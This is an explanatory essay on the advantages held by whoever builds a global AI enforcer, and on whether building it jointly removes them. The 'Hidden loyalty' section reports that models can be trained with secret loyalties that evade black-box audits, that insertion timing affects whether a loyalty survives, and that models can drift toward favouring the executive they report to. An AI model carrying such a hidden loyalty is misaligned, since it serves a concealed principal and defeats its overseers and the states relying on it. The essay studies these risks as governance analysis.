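# Who Builds a Global AI Enforcer: The Builder's Advantage and Whether Joint Construction Removes It

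## What a global AI enforcer would be, and who might build it

A global AI enforcer is an AI system that detects breaches of a worldwide security agreement and can act, or direct action, against them. The agreement might ban a class of weapons or cap the power of the AI systems that states may build. Enforcement might range from cutting a data centre off from the network to using soldiers. No such system exists. Writers on the long-term future of AI have discussed the idea since the early 2000s as one way to keep peace among states once machines outperform people at most intellectual work. A recurring difficulty is that an enforcer strong enough to make every state comply could also rule every state, so it matters who builds it.

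### Enforcers, verifiers and treaty bodies

An AI verifier has a narrower role than an enforcer. It checks whether the parties comply and reports the result, but cannot compel anyone. If a verifier found a state running a forbidden weapons project, governments would still have to decide how to respond, whereas an enforcer could shut the project down or order others to do so. The distinction depends on what happens after the report. If a treaty obliges its members to strike whenever the AI raises an alarm, the AI is directing action and counts as an enforcer, even if it never controls a weapon itself.

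Treaties are usually enforced through bodies staffed by people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites, and governments decide what to do about its findings. Recent plans to restrain AI follow the same pattern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking AI chips. Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) describes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce bans, with penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. Under both plans, people would make the decisions, so delay and political pressure could affect enforcement.

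States might also instruct their own AI systems to refuse any order that would breach the state's treaty commitments, an idea called treaty-following AI. Such a system restrains the state that runs it, whereas a global enforcer would cover all states.

### Models, weights and compute

Today's leading AI systems, or models, consist mainly of very large sets of numbers called weights. The weights determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of text or on practice tasks and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the results. The finished weights are a file, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further for purposes its makers never approved.

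Compute means the chips and the computing work that go into training or running a model. Engineers measure that work in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its training limits in FLOP. Inspectors can count chips, but a file of model weights can cross a border on a small drive.

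A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. That level keeps rising, so an enforcer that outclassed every rival system in its first year might lag behind by its third, and somebody would have to improve it. Developers update a model by training it further or by changing the instructions and software around it. Each update is an opportunity to change what the enforcer does, so parties who trusted it at the start would have to keep checking whoever maintained it.

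Experts also cannot predict what a model will do by reading its numbers. Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the field has "little to no understanding of how these systems function". The paper is an agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants frontier AI development halted.

### Why anyone would want an enforcer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines that greatly exceed human ability. He observed that two nuclear rivals might both be better off without their bombs, but neither disarms because each fears the other will keep some hidden. Inspections can ease this fear, but they cost money and may let spies into secret sites. Bostrom was unsure whether advanced AI would, on balance, make inspection cheaper, because future weapons research could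 take place largely inside computers and leave few physical traces.

Detecting violations is sometimes enough to enforce a treaty, since a party that cheats loses the treaty's benefits once the others withdraw. That threat fails when cheating is so advantageous that the cheater no longer cares how the others respond. For such cases, Bostrom considered an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce the treaty even against its signatories. The signatories would have to trust the agency, and he thought they might if there were reliable methods for choosing an AI's goals and all the parties jointly oversaw the agency's design.

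Such an enforcer is attractive because it could keep an agreement in force even when the parties distrust one another. They would not need to believe one another's promises or be alarmed by a change of government in one country, as long as they all trusted the machine.

Much depends on when the parties build it. Bostrom was describing a world in which several powers already have superintelligent machines. The agency's designers might then be superintelligent, which he expected would greatly improve their odds of solving the control problem, the problem of keeping a very capable machine to the goals its makers intended. States that wanted an enforcer earlier could not assume they would have such designers.

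Bostrom also described a way to defeat even a perfect lie detector. A leader orders subordinates to cheat and to hide it from him, has his own memory of the order erased, and then passes every test honestly. Bostrom's answer was to start monitoring before any party can make such arrangements. Similarly, joint oversight of an enforcer's design that begins after one party has worked alone for two years comes too late to rule out secret arrangements made in that time.

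### A single power at the top

Bostrom acknowledged that his agency would in effect be a singleton if it could enforce treaties that touch the vital security interests of rival states. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. The machine might act only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as security, and go almost unnoticed in daily life.

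A singleton would end problems that independent powers may be unable to solve among themselves, especially arms races. Bostrom also thought that a singleton formed in good time might prevent one state or small group from using a technological lead to take most of the world's resources. But he warned that the singleton might turn out badly. When a state fails today, others can overtake it or intervene, its people can leave, and reformers can use better-run neighbours as a model. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. He thought that creating a singleton was also risky, especially if a nation tried to impose one by force while its opponents still had significant power.

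A state or group might reach that position through a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define it similarly, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make such a lead possible, because whoever sought it would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level.

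Relying on growth alone also looks difficult. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of the idea, one estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing other people's. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

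Such doubts concern a party that tries to win dominance against resistance. An enforcer would gain it by consent, because states would grant it powers by treaty and would have to make it stronger than any one of them for it to do its job. This would create dominance that a lone state might never manage to seize, and the builder would be better placed than anyone else to take control of it.

If one party builds the enforcer, it has a working system before the others do, and its engineers know weaknesses that nobody else has found. It may also have trained in a concealed preference for its own side, and it may keep the means to run, copy or update the system afterwards. If so, the other signatories have submitted to the builder while believing that they submitted to a neutral agreement. The builder's advantage has six parts: head start, hidden loyalty, custody, rule-writing, information and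 know-how. Rivals who foresee this may refuse to sign, or may attack before the enforcer is ready.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) made an early proposal for a machine guardian but gave very little thought to who would build it. The system would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive force of robots. It would hold dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out how to create far more powerful machines safely. Its fixed goals would include a strong inhibition against changing those goals and a mandate to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry them out. It would avoid acts that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was somewhat arbitrary, it would hand control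 of the world to a more intelligent AI.

He argued that as technology advances, smaller groups with less money and skill can do greater harm, and regulators are too slow to stop them. He considered halting technology altogether impractical and permanent restraint undesirable. He also argued that a limited guardian should be much easier to build than a machine that keeps friendly goals while it rewrites and improves itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this last point. According to the *Nanny AI* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, they argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully friendly AI. If they are right, an enforcer would not be much easier to build, and a state that could build one safely could also build much else.

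Goertzel told readers who feared the Nanny would become a dictator that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology, and that a machine with fixed goals has no reason to grow greedy. That may be true of the machine, but the people who choose its goals and install it have human psychology. Goertzel allowed that the Nanny might misread its goals and then refuse correction, which he called a tough problem without a perfect solution. He said only that installing the Nanny would take either one party acting without anyone's permission or more cooperation among the most powerful governments than the world had yet seen, and he thought both were conceivable. A later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, suggests that the Nanny might hold back vastly superhuman machines forever, which would make the identity of its installer matter much more.

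### Who might build it

A single government could try to build a global enforcer. Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project", in which Washington races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They rate its risks of war, of losing control of the AI and of a lasting authoritarian order as high. They prefer an internationally agreed capacity to halt dangerous AI work, and rate its risks of war and loss of control as low and its risk of a lasting authoritarian order as middling. These ratings are the judgement of advocates, but even they see some danger of lasting misrule in their own plan.

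A government that had finished an enforcer could also dictate terms, as Bostrom's discussion of bargaining shows. A party whose consent is essential can commit, publicly and irrevocably, to reject any deal that gives it less than 99 per cent of the gains, which leaves the others to choose between one per cent and nothing. They might protect themselves by committing beforehand to refuse unfair offers, but this too favours whoever moves first.

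Private companies are the most likely source of the technology. Patell and Guest note that companies in the United States currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI, while the government buys from them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for example, have received military awards with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. Rivals may not care about the distinction between company and state. When DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, produced a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as evidence of American state power. The Chinese government would probably see an enforcer built by a Californian laboratory as American, whatever its owners promised.

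Other candidates are a group of allied states, two rivals who design the enforcer together, and a neutral country or international organization that builds it for everyone. Bostrom's suggestion of joint oversight fits the second option, which requires the most cooperation from the parties who trust each other least.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has announced that it is building a global AI enforcer, and US-China talks are at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November, ahead of a meeting of the two leaders in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected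 the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

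## Six ways building the enforcer would give its builder an advantage

Suppose the United States builds the enforcer. Washington funds the project in the first year and has a working model by the end of the second. Rival governments sign the agreement in the third year. In the fourth, Washington hands the system to an international agency, which runs it and updates it every few months.

The early part of this story resembles a plan that Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examined in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive work. Under the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to compel companies to accept contracts, the government might claim so much computing capacity that nobody outside the project could train a frontier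 model. It is debatable whether it could do so without Congress or the courts. Her design includes a team that would develop technology for verifying international agreements, so the project building the most powerful AI would also make the tools for checking everyone else's compliance.

Two remedies could make it matter less who builds the enforcer, but they would work well against some parts of the builder's advantage and hardly at all against others. The builder could publish a specification of what the enforcer must and must not do, and outsiders could compare the system's conduct with it. Rivals would also catch up as the technology spread, and Patell and Guest point out that a state that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until then.

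### Head start

The builder's head start would begin before anyone announced a finished enforcer. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model can become dangerous while it is still in training or in use only inside the laboratory, and that new abilities can surprise even its developers. The engineers would know first, and she suggests that they alert the project's leaders through a channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay in reaching the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Rival governments would have no such channel and might learn of the breakthrough months later.

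From that day until handover, only the builder can use a system able to outmatch every other laboratory. Patell and Guest mention new weapons and devastating cyberattacks as possible uses, but stress that such abilities are speculative. More ordinarily, the builder could use the system to speed up research on its successor. A small lead could then compound into a large one, and by handover the builder could have a better model than the one it is giving away.

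The builder loses sole use of the enforcer at handover but keeps whatever it made before then. A promise not to exploit that period offers weak protection, because the penalties that hold a government to its word today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if their own country gained by it. States usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, but a government with overwhelming power would have less reason to care about future dealings.

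Diffusion would offset the head start only if rivals caught up before the builder could use its lead. Diffusion could well be slow, since a government project would be hoarding chips and guarding its research. Rivals might try to steal the model's weights instead, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help, and this project would have that help. A public specification would not reduce the head start, because it governs what the enforcer does under the agreement, not what the builder does with the same model beforehand. The head start would disappear if the parties had equal access from the first training run, or if several of them had models of similar strength throughout.

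### Hidden loyalty

A model has a secret loyalty if it advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for AI researchers, gives this definition. It also mentions a milder case in a deployed frontier model, which regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

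Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions are a key risk factor for AI-enabled coups. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, who can refuse. The researcher Carl Shulman said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could suddenly replace many of the people whose loyalties used to protect the constitution. A global enforcer would replace inspectors, and perhaps soldiers, in every signatory state at once. Anyone to whom it was secretly loyal could overturn the agreement without their cooperation.

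Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether they could plant a loyalty of this kind. They further trained small open models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some of these, a user with extreme views considers an act that would benefit a certain politician, and the model encourages it. In others, the user lacks extreme views or the act would benefit a different politician, and the model refuses. In new conversations, the models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time when both conditions were met, and at most 1 per cent of the time when the act would benefit a different politician. They behaved almost exactly as before on ordinary requests. Testers who did not know whom the loyalty served could not find it by questioning the models, although a check of the training data did pick out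 suspicious examples. An enforcer's loyalty would have to work across a far wider range of situations than the experiment covered.

The principal does not have to be the builder's government. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists others who might tamper with a model, including foreign states that recruit insiders or break into networks, and employees with an ideology or a grievance. It predicts that a state caught tampering would face diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions, which are minor compared with the benefit of secretly commanding an enforcer.

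Loyalty might also develop unintentionally. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models recommended investments for a fictional company. The models' advice leaned toward the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although they had no instructions to favour anyone. An enforcer that spent two years reporting to American officials might develop a similar bias, and its makers could then deny in good faith that they had planted one.

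An attacker can insert a secret loyalty at any stage of training, but the timing affects whether it lasts. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of an attacker who acts in the ninth month of a year-long run and must make the loyalty survive three more months of legitimate training. An attack near the end avoids this difficulty. Each update after release gives an attacker another chance. Once AI systems train their own successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty to the next one. Handing over the enforcer does not remove the loyalty, which becomes most valuable when other states start to depend on the system.

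A public specification can expose favouritism in its text, but nobody would write a secret loyalty into it. Spreading capability across several laboratories offers more protection. The LessWrong post suggests that models from different laboratories could check one another, because a single principal is unlikely to have corrupted them all. Testers could also check for loyalty to each plausible principal in turn, perhaps 25 high-priority people and another 500 to 2,000 lower-priority insiders. But the post concedes that cross-checking fails if one developer pulls far ahead, and considers this more likely than not. An enforcer designed to outclass every other system would create the same problem. The post also proposes monitoring the messages that staff send to automated researchers, but this assumes an honest developer looking for a rogue employee. In the imagined project, the developer is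 itself under suspicion and keeps the logs.

The builder would lose this advantage if rivals could confirm, from the weights or a complete training record, that the enforcer had no hidden loyalty.

### Custody

Custody means holding the weights, the chips that run them, the off-switch and the power to issue updates. It begins when the builder saves the first copy of the model. At handover the Americans can visibly give up the chips and the switch. It is harder for them to show that they have given up the weights, because they could deliver the file and keep a copy.

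The Global Positioning System (GPS) shows how other states react to custody even when the custodian is an ally. The United States runs the satellites, and people all over the world rely on them. For years its operators deliberately made the public signals less accurate, a practice known as Selective Availability. A receiver calculates its position from the satellites' locations and clock times. Leick, in *Letter from the Editor*, explained that the operators altered the broadcast orbit data and made the clocks waver. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that this would end at midnight on 1 May, and that civilians could then locate themselves up to ten times more accurately.

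After that, users had a promise that, according to *Selective Availability*, a US government web page, Washington has no intention of ever using the feature again. In September 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature, which would make the 2000 decision permanent and remove a source of worry for civilian users. These two steps fit a distinction Patell and Guest draw between a costly signal, which makes a promise damaging to break, and a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible. Buying satellites without the feature is a guarantee, but it rules out only one abuse, because the United States still runs the satellites.

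Europe had not waited for either step. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) made the case for a European system in February of that year, fifteen months before Clinton's announcement. *Prioritise satellite technology says Commission*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, refers to difficulties caused by dependence on American and Russian satellites "over which Europe has no control". CORDIS's *Commission outlines strategy for European role in GNSS development* adds that the existing global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) were under military control, which limited what Europe could do. The Commission planned first to supplement the American and Russian signals and then to develop a new generation of satellites. EUR-Lex's *Satellite navigation*, an official EU summary, describes Galileo as an independent technology to compete with GPS and Russia's GLONASS.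 Europe also hoped for better accuracy and a share of a growing market, so custody was not its only motive.

Lewis (2004) wrote in *Galileo and GPS* that Galileo led to a significant dispute and strong American opposition because it would compete with GPS rather than complement it. By June 2004 the two sides had moved to cooperation. The dispute was between allies, over a service that was free to use and whose known abuse was a loss of accuracy. States under an enforcer would have more to fear and fewer alternatives. A second set of satellites leaves the first intact, but the agreement probably forbids a second AI system strong enough to free a state from the enforcer.

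A specification gives little protection against the custodian, who can change the weights so that the system no longer follows it. Shulman said of automated armies that it is no use for AI systems to refuse an order to overthrow democracy if they do nothing to stop someone illegally reprogramming them. An enforcer that resisted reprogramming would be safer from its former builder, but the agency that owned it might be unable to correct its mistakes. Diffusion might give rivals similar models for their own defence, but it would not let them switch off the enforcer. Custody would no longer matter if no party could run, stop or change the system alone, and if any copy the builder had kept was too old to be useful.

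### Rule-writing

Rule-writing begins at the funding stage, before any model exists, because the engineers need to know what to build. Somebody must define a breach and decide what the enforcer does when the evidence is unclear. A public specification helps most here, since every government can read the rules and object before it signs. For AI systems with military or police power, Shulman would go further and have the parties jointly study how different principles would work in practice, then approve the system's motives by a large supermajority. He compared this with the US Federal Election Commission, where both main political parties have seats because neither would trust a referee from the other.

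Even with a written rule, someone has to choose the numbers. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a clear threshold, requiring companies to notify the government when they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. But Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order, which the next administration revoked, never required companies to run particular tests or report particular abilities. When she wrote, the companies' own safety frameworks differed on how much growth in computing work, adjusted for better algorithms, should trigger new tests. OpenAI tested at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. An enforcer would need many such numbers, and in the imagined project American engineers would choose them.

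The rule-writers have the most discretion in doubtful cases. Suppose the enforcer estimates a probability *p* that a data centre is breaking the agreement. Let *M* be the harm of missing a real breach and *W* the harm of shutting down an innocent site. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W* if the enforcer shuts the site down and *pM* if it leaves the site alone, so shutting it down is better whenever *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). This threshold is 10 per cent if the rule-writers treat a missed breach as nine times worse than a wrongful shutdown, and 50 per cent if they treat the two as equally bad.

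A threshold that applies equally to everyone can still favour the builder. An enforcer trained mainly on American data centres might estimate a 2 per cent chance that an ordinary American site is cheating, and a 12 per cent chance for an equally innocent Chinese site with unfamiliar chips. With the threshold at 10 per cent, it would shut down only the Chinese site. Nobody could find this bias by reading the specification, because it comes from the training data.

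The rules must also specify whose instructions the enforcer follows. Shulman recalled constitutional crises in Latin America in which the president and the congress opposed each other, the supreme court was sometimes divided, and the army ended up choosing the winner. If two officials both claimed to head the international agency, the enforcer would have to choose between them, and its builder might have determined that choice years earlier.

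Handover ends the rule-writing advantage only if the signatories can change what they inherit. They would need joint control over definitions, thresholds and training examples, and a way to amend them that the builder could not block. Diffusion also helps, because before signing, a state with strong AI of its own could simulate how the proposed rules would treat it.

### Information

The builder would gain most of its information advantage after handover, when the enforcer starts work. To detect breaches, the enforcer needs access to data centres, laboratories and perhaps military sites in every signatory state. Shulman expects advanced AI to be very good at working out what is happening at the lower levels of an organisation from mixed data and reports. He was describing how a government could keep track of its own officials during a pandemic, but the same ability applied to foreign laboratories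 would produce intelligence that no spy agency could match.

Who benefits depends on both who can read the logs and who makes the verification equipment. The verification team in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would explore controls built into AI chips. If the builder supplied such equipment to everyone, the builder might collect information through it even after the agency took over the enforcer.

A public specification could limit what leaves each site to a single verdict, breach or no breach. That would protect most secrets, provided the builder could not choose the questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among about a million. Diffusion does not reduce the builder's advantage, because it comes from access, not from a technique that others could learn.

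The builder would lose this advantage if nobody connected to it could read the logs, query the system or service its sensors. It would also lose the advantage if all signatories saw the same data, but then each would expose its secrets to all the others, and the states with the most to hide would probably refuse to sign.

### Know-how

The builder gains know-how throughout the project, starting with the first failed experiment. Its engineers learn which training methods work, which waste months, and what kinds of deception their system tends to miss. The builder can hand over its documents, but the engineers will still remember what they learned and could use it to build a second system outside the agreement.

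Even if the government that hands over the enforcer is honest, its officials will eventually be replaced, and their aims may change as greater power comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A sincere promise may not bind the successors of those who made it, and a later president would inherit laboratories full of people who had already built an enforcer.

Diffusion should reduce this part of the advantage the most, since methods spread as researchers publish and change jobs. But the agreement itself could stop the spread. If it forbids other states to train powerful models, their engineers cannot run the experiments the Americans learned from, and the gap in knowledge stays as wide as it was at signing. Barnett and Scher treat protecting algorithmic secrets as an important question for any plan to control AI, because leaked methods would help terrorists as well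 as governments. That protection would also preserve the builder's lead. If the methods did spread, the builder would lose this advantage, but every state would know how to make a second system, and the enforcer would have to watch all of them more closely.

Publishing everything about the enforcer has a similar drawback. It would put rivals on equal terms with the builder, but it would also give potential cheaters a list of the enforcer's weaknesses. Without publication, only the builder would have that list, and could use it to design a secret project that the enforcer was likely to rate as innocent. Know-how would stop being an advantage if engineers from the other parties had worked on the system from the beginning and learned the same things, or if the enforcer could reliably catch a second system even when the enforcer's own makers had built it.

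## When the advantage is decisive, and when rivals would act to prevent it

How far rivals would go to stop the builder depends on how large they expect its advantage to become. They might tolerate a government that wrote a few rules in its own favour, but risk a war to stop one that could overrule them permanently.

### How a lead compounds

Different growth rates can turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a scenario that runs to 2040, considers what would happen if AI let the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. The American economy would multiply by 2.5 each year and the Chinese by 2. If they started out equal, the American economy would be 1.25 times the size of the Chinese one after one year and about 9.3 times (1.25^10) after ten, with the ratio doubling roughly every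 three years. At more ordinary rates, 3 per cent against 2, the leader would be only about 10 per cent ahead after ten years and would need about 71 years to reach twice the follower's size.

The relative lead does not widen if the follower takes the same path a little later. If both economies grow by 150 per cent a year and China runs six months behind, America's economy stays about 1.6 times as large as China's.

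The gap would widen if the leader's AI sped up its own research, as the builder's model might before handover. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability would have to be extremely fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interrupt it. The system would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the threat of nuclear retaliation. The paper assumes both conditions for the sake of argument.

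Some evidence suggests that followers can stay close without matching the leader's budget. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with much less money and infrastructure than American developers needed for their leading models. DeepSeek's engineers partly credited better algorithms. But one cheap model is weak evidence about a period when the leader's AI does most of the research, because the leader would then probably find better algorithms first.

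### The case for doubt

In his chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a nine-fold economic lead might not allow one nuclear power to coerce another. Until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Now a weak state with nuclear weapons can threaten those cities directly. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion, and American wealth has not made North Korea give them up.

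To escape this threat, an AI-equipped state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, hidden bombers and buried stockpiles, and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. If it took 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the operation would succeed about 37 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 99.99 per cent would bring the total to about 90 per cent, which still leaves one chance in ten of losing cities. The other side could get around a missile defence by smuggling small bombs into the country or hiding them near its ports.

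Fearon also expects slow adoption to reduce the advantage of a technical lead. An AI might have a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones, but people would still have to build the factories and agree on thousands of small decisions despite wanting different things. Rivals can use that time to respond. He allows that an early user of advanced AI might seize marginal territory, and that a state able to disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own could gain a great deal in the short run. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main worry in that case.

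Governments might panic about coming second even if Fearon is right and they have no need to. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were impossible.

### Why an enforcer is decisive by design

Fearon's argument is much less reassuring when the AI is a global enforcer. If the agreement left states in control of their nuclear arsenals, a nuclear state could refuse the enforcer's orders on any matter over which it would risk nuclear war, and the system would enforce the agreement only against weaker states. To bind nuclear states too, the treaty would have to give the enforcer power over their arsenals or the means of launching them. In the scenario behind the growth figures, states similarly hand control of their nuclear missiles to AI systems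 they trust.

The signatories would then have given up the protection on which Fearon relies. Nobody would need a thousand-step strike against hidden submarines, because the submarines' owners would already have accepted the enforcer's authority. Slow adoption would offer little protection, since each government would be installing the system in its own territory. The resulting power would belong to whoever controlled the enforcer, whether that was the agency named in the treaty, the government that built it or someone who had stolen a copy of its keys.

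### Fearon's model of preventive war

Rivals who expect to lose this much power have a reason to act before the enforcer is ready. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thirty years before his chapter on AI, Fearon worked out when such a rival would fight. He argued that war destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some division of what they dispute that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to agree on it is that a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain after it has grown stronger.

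In a version of his model with a builder and a rival, the two share a prize worth 1 in every period, such as a year's benefit from controlling the terms on which they live together. Each period, the builder demands a share *x*, and the rival either accepts the remaining 1 − *x* or goes to war. War costs the rival *c*, and the winner takes the whole prize in that period and all later ones. The builder's chance of winning is *p*₁ in the first period and rises to *p*₂ in every later period. The discount factor *δ* (delta), between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values next period's prize compared with this period's. A prize of 1 in every period is therefore worth 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1/(1 − *δ*).

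Fearon solved the model backwards. Once the builder is stronger, it will demand as much as the rival will accept without fighting. War would then give the rival (1 − *p*₂)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*, and peace would give it (1 − *x*₂)/(1 − *δ*), where *x*₂ is the builder's demand. The builder therefore demands *x*₂ = *p*₂ + *c*(1 − *δ*), which makes the two equal. It might promise to ask for less, but the rival has no reason to believe it, because the builder will gain by breaking the promise.

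In the first period, the most the builder can offer is the entire prize. The best peace the rival can hope for is therefore worth 1 + *δ*(1 − *x*₂)/(1 − *δ*), while war at once is worth (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *δ*) − *c*. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and substituting for *x*₂ turns the value of war into 1 − *p*₁ − *c*(1 − *δ*) and the value of peace into 1 − *δp*₂ − *δc*(1 − *δ*). War is worth more, and the rival attacks, when

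*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

The left side is roughly the power the rival stands to lose, and the right side reflects the losses it would suffer in a war. The rival fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once the builder was stronger, even though it does not expect the builder to attack it later. Neither state in this model is greedy or mistaken about the other.

### A worked example

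Let *δ* be 0.9, so that holding the whole prize in every period is worth 10. The two sides start equal, with *p*₁ = 0.5, and war reduces the rival's payoff by 2. War in the first period therefore gives the rival 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

Suppose a finished enforcer would raise the builder's chance of winning to 0.9. The formula for the builder's demand gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth, so the builder takes everything. Peace then gives the rival at most 1, the whole prize in the first period and nothing afterwards, so it attacks.

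The simple inequality also gives the wrong answer in this example, because it ignores that nobody can demand more than the whole prize. It implies that the rival would attack at any war cost below 31. In fact, the rival would get 5 − *c* from war and 1 from peace, so it attacks only if war costs it less than 4.

If the two states build the enforcer together, and this holds the builder's later chance of winning to 0.55, the builder will demand 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.75 in each later period, leaving the rival 0.25. Peace can then be worth as much as 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 to the rival, more than the 3 it would get from war. To keep the peace, the builder must give up at least three-quarters of the first-period prize. If the builder's later chance of winning passes about 0.58, the rival prefers war even when offered the whole first-period prize. In this example, joint construction therefore prevents a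 war only if it keeps the shift in power below about eight percentage points.

Fearon recognised that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so can save it from attack. He compared this with the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that had gained territory was expected to let others make gains too. In an enforcer project, the equivalent would be sharing know-how and custody, although a state can take back custody more easily than knowledge that foreign engineers have already gained.

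The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell (2006) traced preventive war and two related causes of war to a common mechanism, large and rapid changes in the distribution of power. Suppose that in the example the builder's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in four steps, through 0.57, 0.65 and 0.74. The rival never gains by attacking if the builder gives it more than nine-tenths of the prize in each of the first three periods and six-tenths in the fourth. From the fifth period onwards the rival gets nothing. A builder patient enough to make these concessions could therefore avoid a war and still end up with everything, so a peaceful construction period would not prove that the builder had no advantage.

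### What the model leaves out

Fearon assumed that both sides know exactly how far power will shift, which nobody would know about an enforcer. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Such doubts weaken the case for attack. Suppose the rival thinks there is a probability *q* that the enforcer will work and raise the builder's chance of winning to 0.9, and otherwise expects that chance to stay at 0.5. To the rival, peace can be worth 1 in the first case and 3.7 in the second, while war is worth 3, so it attacks when *q* is above about 26 per cent. To prevent war, the builder would need only to bring the rival's estimate below that figure.

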